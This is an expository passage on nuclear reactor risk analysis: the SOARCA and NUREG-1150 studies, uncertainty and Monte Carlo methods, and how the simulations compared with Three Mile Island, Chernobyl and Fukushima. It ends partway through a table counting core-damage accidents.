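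The analysts estimated the number of cancers using the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. Suppose 5.5 million people each receive 1 millisievert. If the risk of fatal cancer is 5 percent per sievert, a commonly used round figure, each person's added risk is 1 in 20,000. The expected number of deaths is then 275, or zero if doses this small are harmless.

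Researchers couldn't tell which answer is right by counting cases afterwards, because the 275 extra deaths would be spread over decades and hidden among far more cancer deaths from other causes. About 2 in every 1,000 Americans die of cancer each year, which is about 11,000 people in a population this size. Many radiation protection bodies, including ones that use the linear model to set limits, warn against using it to predict deaths from tiny doses to large populations.

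SOARCA therefore also used versions of the model that ignore low doses. One ignores any year in which a person receives less than 6.2 millisieverts, the average American's yearly dose. This cutoff is higher than Pennsylvania's limit for returning home, so it removes most of the exposure that dominated the original result. The estimated cancer risk fell by a factor of about 100 for the smaller releases and 3 for the larger ones. The choice of version doesn't affect the estimate of early deaths, because every version assumes they occur only above a threshold dose.

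### Ninety-two early deaths or none

SOARCA was partly an update of *Technical Guidance for Siting Criteria Development*, a 1982 study by Sandia National Laboratories often called CRAC-II after its computer program. The 1982 study estimated that a very large release would cause 92 early deaths at Peach Bottom and 45 at Surry. In its 2012 report, the NRC compares these figures with essentially no early deaths in SOARCA. The SOARCA rows below assume that the operators' emergency measures fail.

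| Accident | Release begins after | Iodine released | Cesium released | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 study, largest release | 1.5 hours | 45% | 67% | 92 at Peach Bottom, 45 at Surry |
| Peach Bottom, long blackout | 20 hours | 2% | Under 1% | None |
| Peach Bottom, short blackout | 8 hours | 12% | 2% | None |
| Surry, long blackout | 45 hours | Under 1% | Under 1% | None |
| Surry, pipe break outside the containment | 13 hours | 16% | 2% | Almost none |

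"Almost none" means a risk of about 1 in 100 trillion for a person living within a mile of the Surry site's boundary. If this is a yearly risk, like the study's other risk figures, it is small mostly because the accident is rare. The NRC expects one about every 30 million reactor-years. If the accident did happen, someone living there would have about a 1 in 3 million chance of an early death.

The size and timing of the release explain most of the difference. Sandia's team wanted general rules for where to build reactors, so it applied the same five releases to 91 sites, whatever the design of the plant. In the largest release, every safety system fails and the containment is lost after an hour and a half. The sirens for the general emergency sound at that same time on Peach Bottom's timetable. In the second largest, the water sprays and pools work but the containment leaks badly after three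 hours. The 1982 study estimated that this release would cause no early deaths at typical plants.

Research since then has given the NRC physical reasons to expect smaller and later releases. The 1982 team relied on calculations from 1978. In 1981, another NRC study concluded that iodine released from the fuel mostly combines with cesium, forming a compound that is more likely than pure iodine to stay in the vessel or the containment. Experiments at the Phebus facility in France later indicated that most of the cesium combines with molybdenum and forms particles even at 700°C, so much of it settles inside the plant.

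Researchers also ruled out some ways the containment might fail early. One was that molten fuel would fall into water and set off a steam explosion that broke both the vessel and the containment. An international group of experts concluded that this adds little or nothing to the risk. At Surry, analysts had long worried that hot gas could burst a thin tube in a steam generator and let radioactive material bypass the containment. In MELCOR's calculation, a much larger pipe inside the containment breaks minutes later, and most of the material goes into the containment instead.

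New equipment has a limited effect on this comparison, because SOARCA found no early deaths in the long blackout at Peach Bottom even without it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American plants bought portable pumps and generators for large fires and explosions. If operators use them successfully in that blackout, the core never melts. Owners had also made changes that could make an accident worse, such as raising the power of their reactors and keeping fuel in them for longer.

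The gap between the studies is much smaller for cancer. The NRC could not reproduce the 1982 results exactly because the old program was no longer available, so analysts ran the 1982 release through MACCS. SOARCA's cancer risks were lower, but the difference shrank as the analysts included people farther away. *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident* (Lyman, 2011) reports the comparison from a 2010 draft. The 1982 release contained about 29 times as much cesium as the release from the short blackout, but the average risk of fatal cancer within 50 miles of Peach Bottom was only about three times as high.

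The rule about returning home is probably part of the reason. A larger release makes more land uninhabitable, and people who never return to that land receive no further dose from it. The number of cancers then grows more slowly than the release, and the extra harm is the loss of homes and land, which SOARCA didn't report.

### The dispute over SOARCA

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, argued that a factor of three means little in such an uncertain calculation, and that SOARCA had therefore confirmed the 1982 study. He is right that the cancer results are close at 50 miles, but the predicted early deaths fell from dozens to essentially none.

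Lyman also converted the draft's risks into numbers of deaths. An average risk of 70 in a million means 385 deaths from cancer among the 5.5 million people within 50 miles of Peach Bottom after the long blackout. He calculated 880 for the short blackout. The NRC preferred to report the risk to an individual, which it could compare with its safety goals. The two measures are consistent, but each omits something a reader might want to know. Lyman's totals apply to the draft, which estimated a larger release for the long blackout than the final report did.

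These figures are averages over many kinds of weather. Lyman pointed out that the 1982 study estimated 2,800 cancer deaths within 500 miles of Peach Bottom on average, but 37,000 in the worst weather. Using a similar ratio, he suggested that the short blackout might cause up to 10,000 deaths within 50 miles in the worst weather. This is a rough guess because the ratio comes from a different release and a much larger area. But his complaint that the NRC published no worst-weather figures is fair, because emergency planners need those as well as an average.

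Lyman also doubted that the portable equipment would work in a real emergency. The NRC ran each scenario with and without it but didn't estimate how likely the operators were to succeed. Peach Bottom kept some of this equipment outdoors under a tarp, and for the successful cases the NRC assumed that it would survive the earthquake.

His main objection to the choice of scenarios was that SOARCA had never simulated the kind of accident behind the largest 1982 release, a large pipe break followed by early failure of the containment. The NRC analysed scenarios expected to damage a core at least once in a million reactor-years, or once in 10 million if they might bypass the containment or break it early. It also kept a few rarer ones that earlier studies had found important. It estimated that a large pipe break would damage the core at Peach Bottom about once in a billion reactor-years, and said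 the containment would fail in only some of those accidents.

If that frequency is right, the omission makes little difference to the total risk. Even if every large break led to the 1982 release and killed 92 people, large breaks would cause an average of one early death in about 11 million reactor-years. But SOARCA's own scenarios cause almost no early deaths, so nearly all the risk of early death must come from the accidents it left out.

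The NRC also excluded several whole classes of accident, and gave its reasons.

| Left out | The NRC's reason |
|---|---|
| Accidents at both reactors on a site | Its safety goals apply to each reactor separately, and the results suggest that the risk to an individual would stay low, although only a full analysis could confirm this |
| Accidents at low power or during shutdown | The containment may be open, but the fuel produces less heat and is easier to cool, and the 1982 study covered only full power |
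| Earthquakes that break the containment and damage the core | Nobody can yet estimate the size of the hole well, and a fair comparison would include the harm the earthquake does by itself |
| Fires and leaks in pools of used fuel | New safety measures and better models indicate that the risk is low |
| Deliberate attacks | The details might help an attacker |

The reply about two reactors is only partly convincing. Two small doses may still add up to a small dose. But an earthquake that blacks out one reactor at Peach Bottom would probably black out the other, and the successful cases assume that the operators have only one damaged reactor to handle. Peach Bottom had arranged for enough portable equipment for both at once, but SOARCA didn't test whether the crew could use it.

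Leaving out the strongest earthquakes is harder to defend. If analysts don't know how large a hole would be, they can try several sizes and report the range. Such an earthquake could also damage roads and open the containment early, which would remove the long delay that gives people time to escape in SOARCA's other scenarios. The NRC acknowledges that unstudied events could affect its results and advises caution with any estimated risk below 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, which includes all of SOARCA's cancer risks for people within 10 miles.

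## Carrying uncertainty through to the result

SOARCA's estimate that about 2 percent of the core's iodine would escape from Peach Bottom came from a single run of MELCOR. The analysts had to choose one value for each input, such as how long the batteries last or how soon the relief valve sticks, and they knew few of these values exactly. An uncertainty analysis repeats the calculation with many different inputs to find out how much the result could change.

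### Chance and lack of knowledge

The wind direction on the day of an accident is a matter of chance. Years of measurements show how often the wind blows toward each town, but more measurements won't show which way it will blow during an accident. The temperature at which a mixture of molten fuel and zirconium starts to flow, however, has a definite value that experiments could determine. Uncertainty about that value comes from lack of knowledge, and analysts call it epistemic uncertainty.

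The difference can matter even when the probabilities look the same. Imagine two countries with 100 reactors each, where engineers put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. In the first country, they are sure of this rate. In the second, they think there is a 90 percent chance that their reactors never melt and a 10 percent chance that a hidden flaw makes them melt once in 1,000 reactor-years. Both countries should expect 0.3 melts over 30 years. But the chance of two or more melts is about 4 percent in the first country and 8 percent in the second, because the flaw would affect every reactor. The second country can also look for the flaw and fix it, while the first would learn nothing new by studying its reactors further.

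### Monte Carlo simulation

Most uncertainty analyses use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws the inputs at random. The iodine example from the previous section, which gave a dose of 0.14 sieverts, shows how it works. Suppose the weather is fixed but the analysts are unsure about three other inputs. They are 90 percent confident that the true release is within a factor of 10 of their estimate, and that the concentration in the air and the dose per becquerel are each within a factor of 3. The computer draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the dose, records it and starts again. Four runs might look like this.

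| Release | Concentration | Dose per becquerel | Resulting dose (sieverts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 × estimate | 2 × estimate | 0.8 × estimate | 0.07 |
| 4 × estimate | 0.5 × estimate | 1.5 × estimate | 0.42 |
| 0.1 × estimate | 1.2 × estimate | 0.6 × estimate | 0.01 |
| 1.5 × estimate | 3 × estimate | 2 × estimate | 1.26 |

After 10,000 runs, the analysts sort the doses from lowest to highest. The 500th is the 5th percentile, the 5,000th is the median and the 9,500th is the 95th percentile. If each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, these doses are about 0.009, 0.14 and 2.3 sieverts. The 95th percentile is 16 times the median. Multiplying the three inputs' high values would give a dose 90 times the median, but all three are rarely that high in the same run.

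The runs also show that the release is the input most worth studying. If the analysts knew it exactly, the range would shrink from a factor of 16 either way to a factor of 5. Knowing the dose per becquerel exactly would shrink it only to a factor of 13.

For a formula this simple, algebra gives the same answer. MELCOR can't be reduced to such a formula, so analysts have to run it many times, and each run is slow. They often reduce the number of runs with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equally likely slices and draws once from every slice, so even a small sample includes extreme values. They can use two loops to keep chance separate from lack of knowledge. The outer loop draws the epistemic inputs, and for each draw the inner loop runs through many kinds of weather.

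### Inputs that are wrong together

The dose example assumed that the errors in its inputs were unrelated. This assumption can make a result look much more certain than it is.

Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is the sum of six scenarios, each estimated at 1 per million reactor-years with a standard deviation of the same size. If the correlation between any two estimates is ρ, the standard deviation of the sum, as a fraction of the total, is

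√((1 + 5ρ) / 6)

With no correlation, this is 1/√6, or 41 percent. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 50 percent, a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 76 percent, and perfect correlation among the six estimates raises it to 100 percent.

Correlations like these are common. All six scenarios might depend on the same diesel generators, and if those fail twice as often as the analysts think, all six estimates are too low. If a computer instead draws a separate failure rate for each scenario, some will usually be high and others low, so the errors partly cancel. With more scenarios, independent draws understate the uncertainty even more. For 100 equal scenarios, they give a spread of 10 percent, while a correlation of 0.1 gives 33 percent. Touzet and colleagues say that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between probabilities.

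When barriers have to fail together, drawing their failure rates independently can also make the average risk too low. Suppose two valves of the same type stand in a row. Analysts think each fails once in 10,000 uses, but allow a 10 percent chance that this type fails once in 100. If the computer draws one rate and uses it for both valves, the average chance that both fail is about 1 in 100,000. If it draws a separate rate for each valve, the average is about 1 in 840,000. The valves should share a rate because the analysts are uncertain about the type, not about each valve separately. This differs from common-cause failure because, at any given rate, one valve's failure doesn't make the other's more likely.

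### Asking experts about five plants

Some inputs have almost no data behind them. One is the probability that a blackout will cause a leak through the seals around the shafts of the main coolant pumps. At many pressurized-water reactors these seals need cooling, and in a blackout they may fail and let water out of the reactor. For such inputs, the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150, relied on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. The study covered five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom, and followed criticism that the error ranges in Rasmussen's 1975 study were too narrow.

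The NRC set up seven panels of 3 to 10 experts from industry, universities, and the agency and its contractors. Specialists in decision analysis trained them to express their judgments as probabilities and warned them about overconfidence. The experts practised on almanac questions with known answers. Each panel then heard presentations of the evidence, often over several days, and could add or drop questions.

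The experts had one to four months to do their own analyses. They then met again to explain their methods, but they didn't discuss their probabilities, because people in a group tend to drift toward agreement. Staff interviewed the experts afterward, nearly always one at a time, turned their answers into probability distributions, and gave each expert equal weight in the average. Each expert checked the staff's version of his or her judgment.

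The NRC chose equal weights because studies had found that this simple method worked best. Other elicitation methods give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Neither approach removes an error that all the experts share. If ten experts' errors were independent, the average of their estimates would have about 32 percent of the error of a single expert. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, which is plausible for people who have read the same papers, the average would have 74 percent.

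For accidents that start inside the plant, the 95th percentile of the core damage frequency was roughly 10 to 100 times the 5th, depending on the plant. These are the NRC's published figures for Surry, expressed per million reactor-years.

| Cause of core damage | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All internal causes | 6.8 | 23 | 40 | 130 |
| Long blackout (an internal cause) | 0.61 | 8.2 | 22 | 95 |
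| Reactor water bursting into low-pressure pipes (an internal cause) | 0.000038 | 0.049 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Fire | 0.54 | 8.3 | 11 | 38 |
| Earthquake, Livermore hazard estimates | 0.39 | 15 | 120 | 440 |
| Earthquake, industry hazard estimates | 0.30 | 6.1 | 25 | 100 |

In the third row, water escapes when two valves in series both fail, and an expert panel had to estimate how often such valves fail. The 95th percentile is about 140,000 times the 5th, and the mean is over 30 times the median because a few pessimistic draws contribute most of the average. Reporting only the median would make this accident look negligible, even though its release bypasses the containment. A mean that depends this much on rare draws is also hard to calculate precisely. The NRC warned that a different random sample could change a mean by about a factor of two.

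These ranges also limit what a comparison between plants can show. The NRC was fairly confident that Grand Gulf in Mississippi had a lower core damage frequency from internal causes than Surry, but it saw no significant difference between Surry and Sequoyah in Tennessee.

NUREG-1150 varied only one input to its health calculation, the weather, because the schedule left no time to vary the others. Its published ranges for harm to the public therefore omit important uncertainties, such as the uncertainty in the cancer risk per sievert.

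### The Peach Bottom blackout, 865 times

More than twenty years later, the NRC and Sandia varied both halves of the calculation together for SOARCA's long blackout at Peach Bottom. *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses Project* (Mattie, Gauntt and colleagues, 2016) describes 865 runs that varied 21 MELCOR inputs and 350 MACCS inputs. The team sorted the MACCS inputs into 20 groups and took many of their ranges from American and European expert elicitations. The predicted risk of early death was still essentially zero, and the consequences still much smaller than in the 1982 study.

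To find the most influential inputs, the team fitted statistical models to the runs, using four methods because some inputs matter only in combination. For example, how far a relief valve stays open after heat disables it makes no difference if the valve has already stuck from wear. Mattie and colleagues rank the inputs by their influence on the release and on cancer, and Bixler, Osborn and colleagues (2013), in *SOARCA Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Long-Term Station Blackout Uncertainty Analysis*, also rank them by their influence on early deaths.

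| Result | Most influential inputs, in order |
|---|---|
| Size and timing of the release | Chance of the relief valve sticking from wear; chemical form of the cesium and iodine; battery life; how far the valve stays open after heat disables it; size of the hole in the containment wall |
| Risk of fatal cancer within 10 to 50 miles | Speed at which particles settle in dry weather; chance of the valve sticking from wear; risk factor for cancers without a separate model |
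| Risk of early death within 2 miles | How much material rain washes out; chance of the valve sticking from wear; how far the valve stays open after heat disables it; dose at which damage to bone marrow can kill; sideways spread of the plume |

The relief valve appears in every row, so testing such valves in accident conditions is an obvious use of research money. But the input with the most influence on cancer is how fast cesium settles, which has nothing to do with the plant. Faster settling leaves more cesium on the ground, where it exposes people who return home. Even perfect knowledge of the reactor would not remove that uncertainty.

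Bixler and colleagues put the yearly risk of fatal cancer from this scenario at roughly 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100 million for an average person living near the plant. This range leaves out several sources of uncertainty. The team didn't vary the frequency of the blackout. For the long blackout at Surry in NUREG-1150, the 95th percentile of the frequency was about 150 times the 5th, so including this uncertainty at Peach Bottom could widen the range a good deal. The range also leaves out the effect of changing the rule about when people may return home, which the team tested in a separate analysis.

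As in the original study, the team averaged each result over the weather. The range is therefore a range of averages, and it still leaves out the worst-weather figures that Lyman complained were missing.

The NRC and Sandia later did similar analyses for Surry and Sequoyah. Ghosh, Bixler and colleagues (2022) summarise these analyses together with the Peach Bottom work.

### How much analysis a decision needs

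Seven expert panels and hundreds of computer runs are expensive, and many decisions don't need them. In *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, Paté-Cornell (1996) distinguishes six levels of treating uncertainty, numbered 0 to 5. The last column of the table below gives examples of decisions for which each level could be enough.

| Level | What the analyst produces | Decision it could support |
|---|---|---|
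| 0 | A named hazard or way of failing | Removing a hazard that is cheap to remove |
| 1 | The worst possible case | Accepting a technology whose worst case is tolerable |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | Deciding how many emergency supplies to store |
| 3 | A best estimate | Choosing between options when one is clearly better |
| 4 | A single risk curve | Choosing between many small accidents and a few large ones |
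| 5 | A family of risk curves | Setting a rule for many plants, or deciding whether to pay for research first |

WASH-740 was a level 1 analysis, and the UK's reasonable worst cases are close to level 2. SOARCA's original results were best estimates, averaged over the weather. NUREG-1150 reached level 5. Each draw of the epistemic inputs gives one frequency-consequence curve. The shape of each curve reflects chance, and the spread among curves from many draws reflects lack of knowledge.

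Averaging the bundle into a single curve gives the overall chance of each size of accident, which is usually enough for one decision about one plant. But the averaged curve is a poor basis for rules that cover a whole fleet. In the example of the two countries, the average rate is the same, but only the second risks having the same flaw in all 100 reactors. The averaged curve wouldn't show that risk, or that searching for the flaw might be worth the cost.

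Going up a level is worthwhile if it might change the decision. If a $500 valve removes a hazard, nobody needs to know whether the hazard would have killed someone once in a thousand years or once in a million.

### Errors that sampling doesn't reveal

Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain the result is, assuming the model is right. If the model has a wrong equation or lacks a scenario, every run has the same fault, and adding runs makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

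The two earthquake rows for Surry show how much the choice of model can matter. The NRC used two sets of hazard estimates that it considered equally valid, one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body. The rest of the calculation was identical. Livermore allowed for much more uncertainty about how shaking weakens with distance, while the industry team divided the region into finer earthquake zones. The mean from Livermore's estimates was nearly five times the mean from the industry's. It was also above the industry's 95th percentile, so an analyst who had only the industry's estimates would have thought such a high value very unlikely.

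The choice of estimates also affects what the owner should fix. Earthquakes are a bigger danger than all internal causes together under Livermore's estimates, but a smaller one under the industry's. Both sets rank earthquakes above fires, so an owner could choose between those two without settling the dispute. The NRC published both results, which is more informative than publishing an average that neither team believed.

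Hundreds of runs can also fail to reveal ordinary mistakes in a model. In *MELCOR 2.2 Benchmarks of Peach Bottom NUREG/CR-7155 Uncertainty Analysis*, Wagner, Faucett and colleagues (2020) list corrections made to the Peach Bottom model after the 865 runs. The old model used a figure for heat loss from the reactor vessel that came from the plant's safety report, and apparently nobody had noticed that the figure already allowed for insulation. The corrected value is about ten times as high.

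A more important correction was to the temperatures at which molten fuel spreads toward the steel containment wall. In the old model, the melt began to spread at about 1,150°C and flowed most easily at about 1,400°C, the temperatures at which concrete starts and finishes melting. In the new model, the melt must be hotter than molten steel, which is at about 1,430°C, to spread at all, and it flows most easily only above about 1,970°C. The team had varied how deep the melt had to be before it spread and how large a hole it would make in the wall, but had kept the temperatures fixed. The old model also assumed that a valve stuck from wear would stay fully open, although it might stick partly open. The valve and the hole had correctly been ranked as important, but the runs couldn't show that the rules governing them needed changing.

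A missing scenario is harder to find than a wrong number, because sampling can't reveal it. Analysts recognised the failure of pump seals as a scenario only after the 1975 study, and including it raised the estimated frequency of small leaks at Surry tenfold. The NRC's total for internal causes was still lower than in 1975, partly because the owner had connected the emergency systems of the plant's two reactors.

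Reviewers of NUREG-1150 advised caution about any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the study might have missed some events. Grand Gulf's median was about 1 in a million. A missed scenario with a frequency of 1 in 200,000 would raise Surry's mean for internal causes by about an eighth, but it would multiply Grand Gulf's median by about six.

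## How the simulations compared with real accidents

Since Rasmussen's team published its study in 1975, three accidents have destroyed reactor cores at commercial nuclear plants: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011). A simulation can fail by leaving out a scenario, misjudging its likelihood or miscalculating how much radioactive material would escape, and the three accidents exposed different failures.

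### Three Mile Island

The accident began when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down, but the valve then stuck open. Water escaped through it for more than two hours, while an indicator in the control room made the valve appear closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators turned them down because a gauge reading led them to think the reactor had too much water. About half the core melted, but the reactor vessel and the containment held.

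Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, and a valve stuck open is a small leak. But the NRC admits in its history that the study had no scenario in which operators misread a gauge and turn off pumps they need. The study analysed a Westinghouse reactor, while Three Mile Island's came from Babcock & Wilcox. On Babcock & Wilcox reactors, the relief valve opened whenever the main water supply failed, so it had many more chances to stick.

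In 1980 three researchers working for the NRC's reactor safeguards committee calculated how likely the accident would have been according to the 1975 study's methods. The study's event trees produced meaningless results, so the researchers drew a new tree for Babcock & Wilcox reactors.

| Event | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The main water supply to the steam generators stops | 3 times per reactor-year |
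| The relief valve opens and sticks | 3 in 100 |
| The operators have not already blocked the valve off | 1 in 2 |
| All three operators wrongly turn down the emergency pumps | 0.3³, or 2.7 in 100 |
| All three overlook the stuck valve for about 15 minutes | 0.5³, or 12.5 in 100 |
| The whole sequence | About 1.5 per 10,000 reactor-years |

The cubes come from a rule in the 1975 study, which assumed that people in a control room make mistakes independently. At Three Mile Island, the operators were looking at the same gauge and had similar training. If the whole crew shares one mistaken belief, the cubes no longer apply and the estimate rises to 1 in 150 reactor-years. Électricité de France, the French power company, found an even larger increase, from 3 in 10 million when it applied the 1975 method directly to as much as 6 in 1,000 when it linked the events through the operators' errors.

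Babcock & Wilcox reactors had run for about 30 reactor-years by then. The chance of such an accident in that time was about 0.5 percent using the researchers' figure and 18 percent using the figure without the cubes. One accident can't prove which figure is right, but it fits the second much better.

The researchers pointed out that anyone could have done their calculation before the accident, because the data and the method already existed. Anyone could have done the arithmetic, but the researchers knew from the accident which events to put in the tree. The committee itself warned that the probability of a past event is "ill-defined", because it depends on how broadly one describes the event. For example, a valve sticking open at some Babcock & Wilcox plant was almost routine, while the exact course of the accident was extremely unlikely.

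Some of the study's failure rates were close to those observed in practice. Relief valves had failed to close about 3 times in 150, compared with the study's rate of 1 in 100. But pumps driven by steam turbines generally failed 10 to 100 times as often as the study had assumed. The NRC's staff thought the newer data might triple the estimated chance of a core melt.

The same thing had nearly happened before. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also turned off the emergency pumps. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor had been running at only 9 percent power with fresh fuel, so it produced little decay heat. Yet a year later, some of the Lewis group's reviewers were reassured by how few near misses there had been, and did not count Davis-Besse among them.

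The containment performed roughly as the 1975 study had led people to expect. According to the NRC, the plant released about 14 million curies (a curie is 37 billion decays per second) of noble gases but only 15 curies of iodine-131. That was less than a millionth of the iodine-131 in the core. Most of the rest stayed dissolved in water, stuck to surfaces or ended up in charcoal filters.

Many people concluded that earlier studies had greatly exaggerated the releases from all such accidents. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency rejected this conclusion in *Radionuclide Source Terms from Severe Accidents to Nuclear Power Plants* (1987) because later experiments and analysis did not support it. The release depends on the plant's design and whether its containment works.

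### Chernobyl

The Western risk studies did not cover the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, so they did not estimate the likelihood of the accident. The OECD NEA's *Chernobyl* notes that RBMKs existed only in Soviet republics.

In an American reactor, the cooling water also slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, so the reaction weakens when the water boils away. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, and the water's main effect is to absorb some of them. Boiling therefore tends to strengthen the reaction, which makes more heat and steam. The NRC estimated that this effect was 1.5 times its normal strength at the time of the Chernobyl accident, because the operators had pulled out nearly all the control rods.

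Pushing the rods back in could also briefly raise the power before reducing it. The Chernobyl plant's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, reports that engineers had measured this surge in December 1983, during tests at a reactor in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. The responsible institutes considered the problem, but improvements to the RBMK came slowly or not at all.

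The accident happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the plant's managers had asked for comments on the plan, received no reply and taken that as approval. Nobody who understood how the reactor worked had reviewed the plan.

Experts still disagree about what started the explosion. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes two explanations, one starting with water boiling as the pumps slowed and the other with the rods being inserted. The IAEA's advisory group mostly blamed the operators in its first account, but later put more weight on the reactor's design.

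The accident's relevance to other reactors depends on which part of it one considers. The IAEA's group decided that the accident did not affect the group's conclusions about water-cooled reactors with strong containments. The NRC's *Task CH5* likewise found no exact parallel in American reactors to the explosion that broke up the core, though the agency had its staff look for similar effects. These judgments are reasonable as physics, but any plant could have an unreviewed test or a known defect that nobody has fixed. In *Failing the Grade*, a critique from the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2000) complained that American PRAs assumed plants met all safety requirements and had no design faults, although owners reported more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems each year.

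The Chernobyl release is a poor test of the physical models because its size is uncertain. Soviet officials first estimated that 20 percent of the iodine-131 and 13 percent of the cesium-137 had escaped, but later estimates are 50 to 60 percent and 20 to 40 percent. Iglesias, Hunt and colleagues, in *The Relevance of Chernobyl to LWR and PHWR Source Term Experimental Programs*, found the data so sparse and inconsistent that they could only set limits on what had happened inside the fuel. The later estimates are of the same order as the largest release in Sandia's 1982 study, which was 45 percent of the iodine and 67 percent of the cesium. A release of that size is therefore physically possible, at least from a reactor that explodes and has no strong containment.

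### Fukushima Daiichi

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. Its diesel generators started, but about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded most of them, along with much of the plant's electrical equipment. Three of the six reactors melted down over the next four days.

Researchers already knew what happens in a reactor without power. In 1975, Rasmussen's team had identified a blackout as an important way for a core to melt. The NRC also had a draft of SOARCA's results before the accident, and Peach Bottom's reactors and containments are of the same general type as those that failed. But SOARCA's estimate of how often a blackout would occur was for one caused by an earthquake in Pennsylvania, so it couldn't show how often the sea would flood a plant in Japan.

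The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a large offshore earthquake could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres to the site. The reactors that melted stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. Managers asked for more research and did not build new defences. Geologists had also found sand that a tsunami carried far inland on the coast to the north in 869. If such waves occur about once every 1,000 years and each one disables the power supply, the core damage frequency is about 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, however reliable the generators are in dry conditions.

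Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) write in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* that PRAs of the time usually treated a plant as a single reactor in undisturbed surroundings. The analyses neglected floods and earthquakes that affect a large area, as well as other sources of radiation such as pools of used fuel. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled several reactors, and their accidents then made each other worse. An explosion at Unit 1 damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid for the neighbouring reactors, and another at Unit 3 interrupted work on Unit 2. Hydrogen from Unit 3 also exploded in the Unit 4 building, where the reactor held no fuel. Multiplying three single-reactor estimates together would have missed nearly all of this risk.

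The reactors also lost cooling at very different times. Unit 1 lost nearly all its cooling when the water arrived, and its core began to melt within hours. In Unit 2, a steam-driven pump ran for almost three days without battery power. SOARCA's analysts had assumed that the equivalent pump at Peach Bottom would stop about an hour after the batteries ran out.

Researchers inferred the Fukushima release from radiation readings, weather records and computer models because nobody measured it directly, so the "measured" figure is itself partly a simulation. *FAST-1* (Guglielmelli and Rocchi, 2014), for example, used a fast emergency-response code and compared the result with other calculations and some measurements. The United Nations committee that assesses radiation estimated that about 2 to 8 percent of the iodine-131 and 1 to 3 percent of the cesium-137 in the three reactors escaped into the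 air.

These figures are close to SOARCA's for the two simulated Peach Bottom blackouts, in which 2 to 12 percent of the iodine and up to 2 percent of the cesium was released. The match is good evidence that the models estimate the general size of such a release correctly, but it can't confirm the details because none of the Fukushima reactors followed either scenario.

SOARCA's prediction of essentially no early deaths from radiation also held at Fukushima. But its results left out the harms that mattered most there. More than 150,000 people left their homes, some for good, and dozens of elderly patients died during or soon after a badly organised evacuation.

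### Checks on the physical models

Experiments can test the codes under conditions that are better known than those in an accident. The largest were the Phebus tests, which French researchers and their international partners ran between 1993 and 2004. In most of the tests, the researchers melted about 20 fuel rods, each a metre long, in a small research reactor. Steam carried the radioactive material through a model of a plant's pipes and into a tank that represented the containment.

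The codes were generally accurate on temperatures, hydrogen and the total amount of iodine and cesium that left the fuel. But the rods collapsed several hundred degrees below the melting point of pure uranium dioxide, and modellers had to adjust their codes to match. Most codes also predicted that nearly all the iodine would reach the tank as particles, but some arrived as a gas. Silver from the control rods trapped much of the iodine in the water at the bottom. A power reactor has tens of thousands of rods, so researchers can learn little from tests on this scale about how a large mass of molten fuel breaks through a vessel.

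Several years after the Three Mile Island accident, cameras and samples showed that about 20 tons of molten material had flowed to the bottom of the reactor vessel without breaking through. Engineers had trouble explaining why the steel had survived.

After Fukushima, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency organised a benchmark in which teams from Japan, the United States, Europe and elsewhere reconstructed the accident with different computer codes, including MELCOR. The teams received the same information about the plant and the same recorded pressures and water levels. Nearly all of them concluded that most of Unit 1's core had melted and left the reactor vessel. For Units 2 and 3, the calculations differed on whether the vessel had failed. Robots later found what appeared to be fuel debris beneath both vessels.

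The teams had to adjust their models to match the records. They didn't know how much of the water from the fire engines had reached the cores, because some had leaked into other pipes. They also didn't know when each containment had started to leak or how large the hole was. In Unit 2, the pressure in the containment rose more slowly than the codes predicted. Several analysts matched the slower rise by assuming that seawater had flooded the room around the large pool of water below the reactor and cooled the pool from outside.

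That assumption is plausible, but if a model has been adjusted to fit a pressure curve, the fit isn't evidence that the model is accurate. More water makes more steam, and a bigger leak lets more steam out, so different combinations of water and leak size can produce the same pressure but different releases. The debris was a better test because the robots found it after the early calculations. Judged against the debris, the codes described the accident well overall but did not reliably predict whether a particular vessel would fail.

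### Counting melted cores

Sornette and colleagues count three to five core-damage accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether Fukushima is counted as one accident or three. In PRAs that regulators have accepted, the estimated frequency of core damage is mostly between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and that of a large early release is about ten times lower. The table uses 15,000 reactor-years and assumes that accidents are independent and equally likely in every year of operation.

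| Accidents included | Calculated frequency per reactor-year | Expected number | Actual number | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage, Fukushima as one accident | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 3 | 19% |
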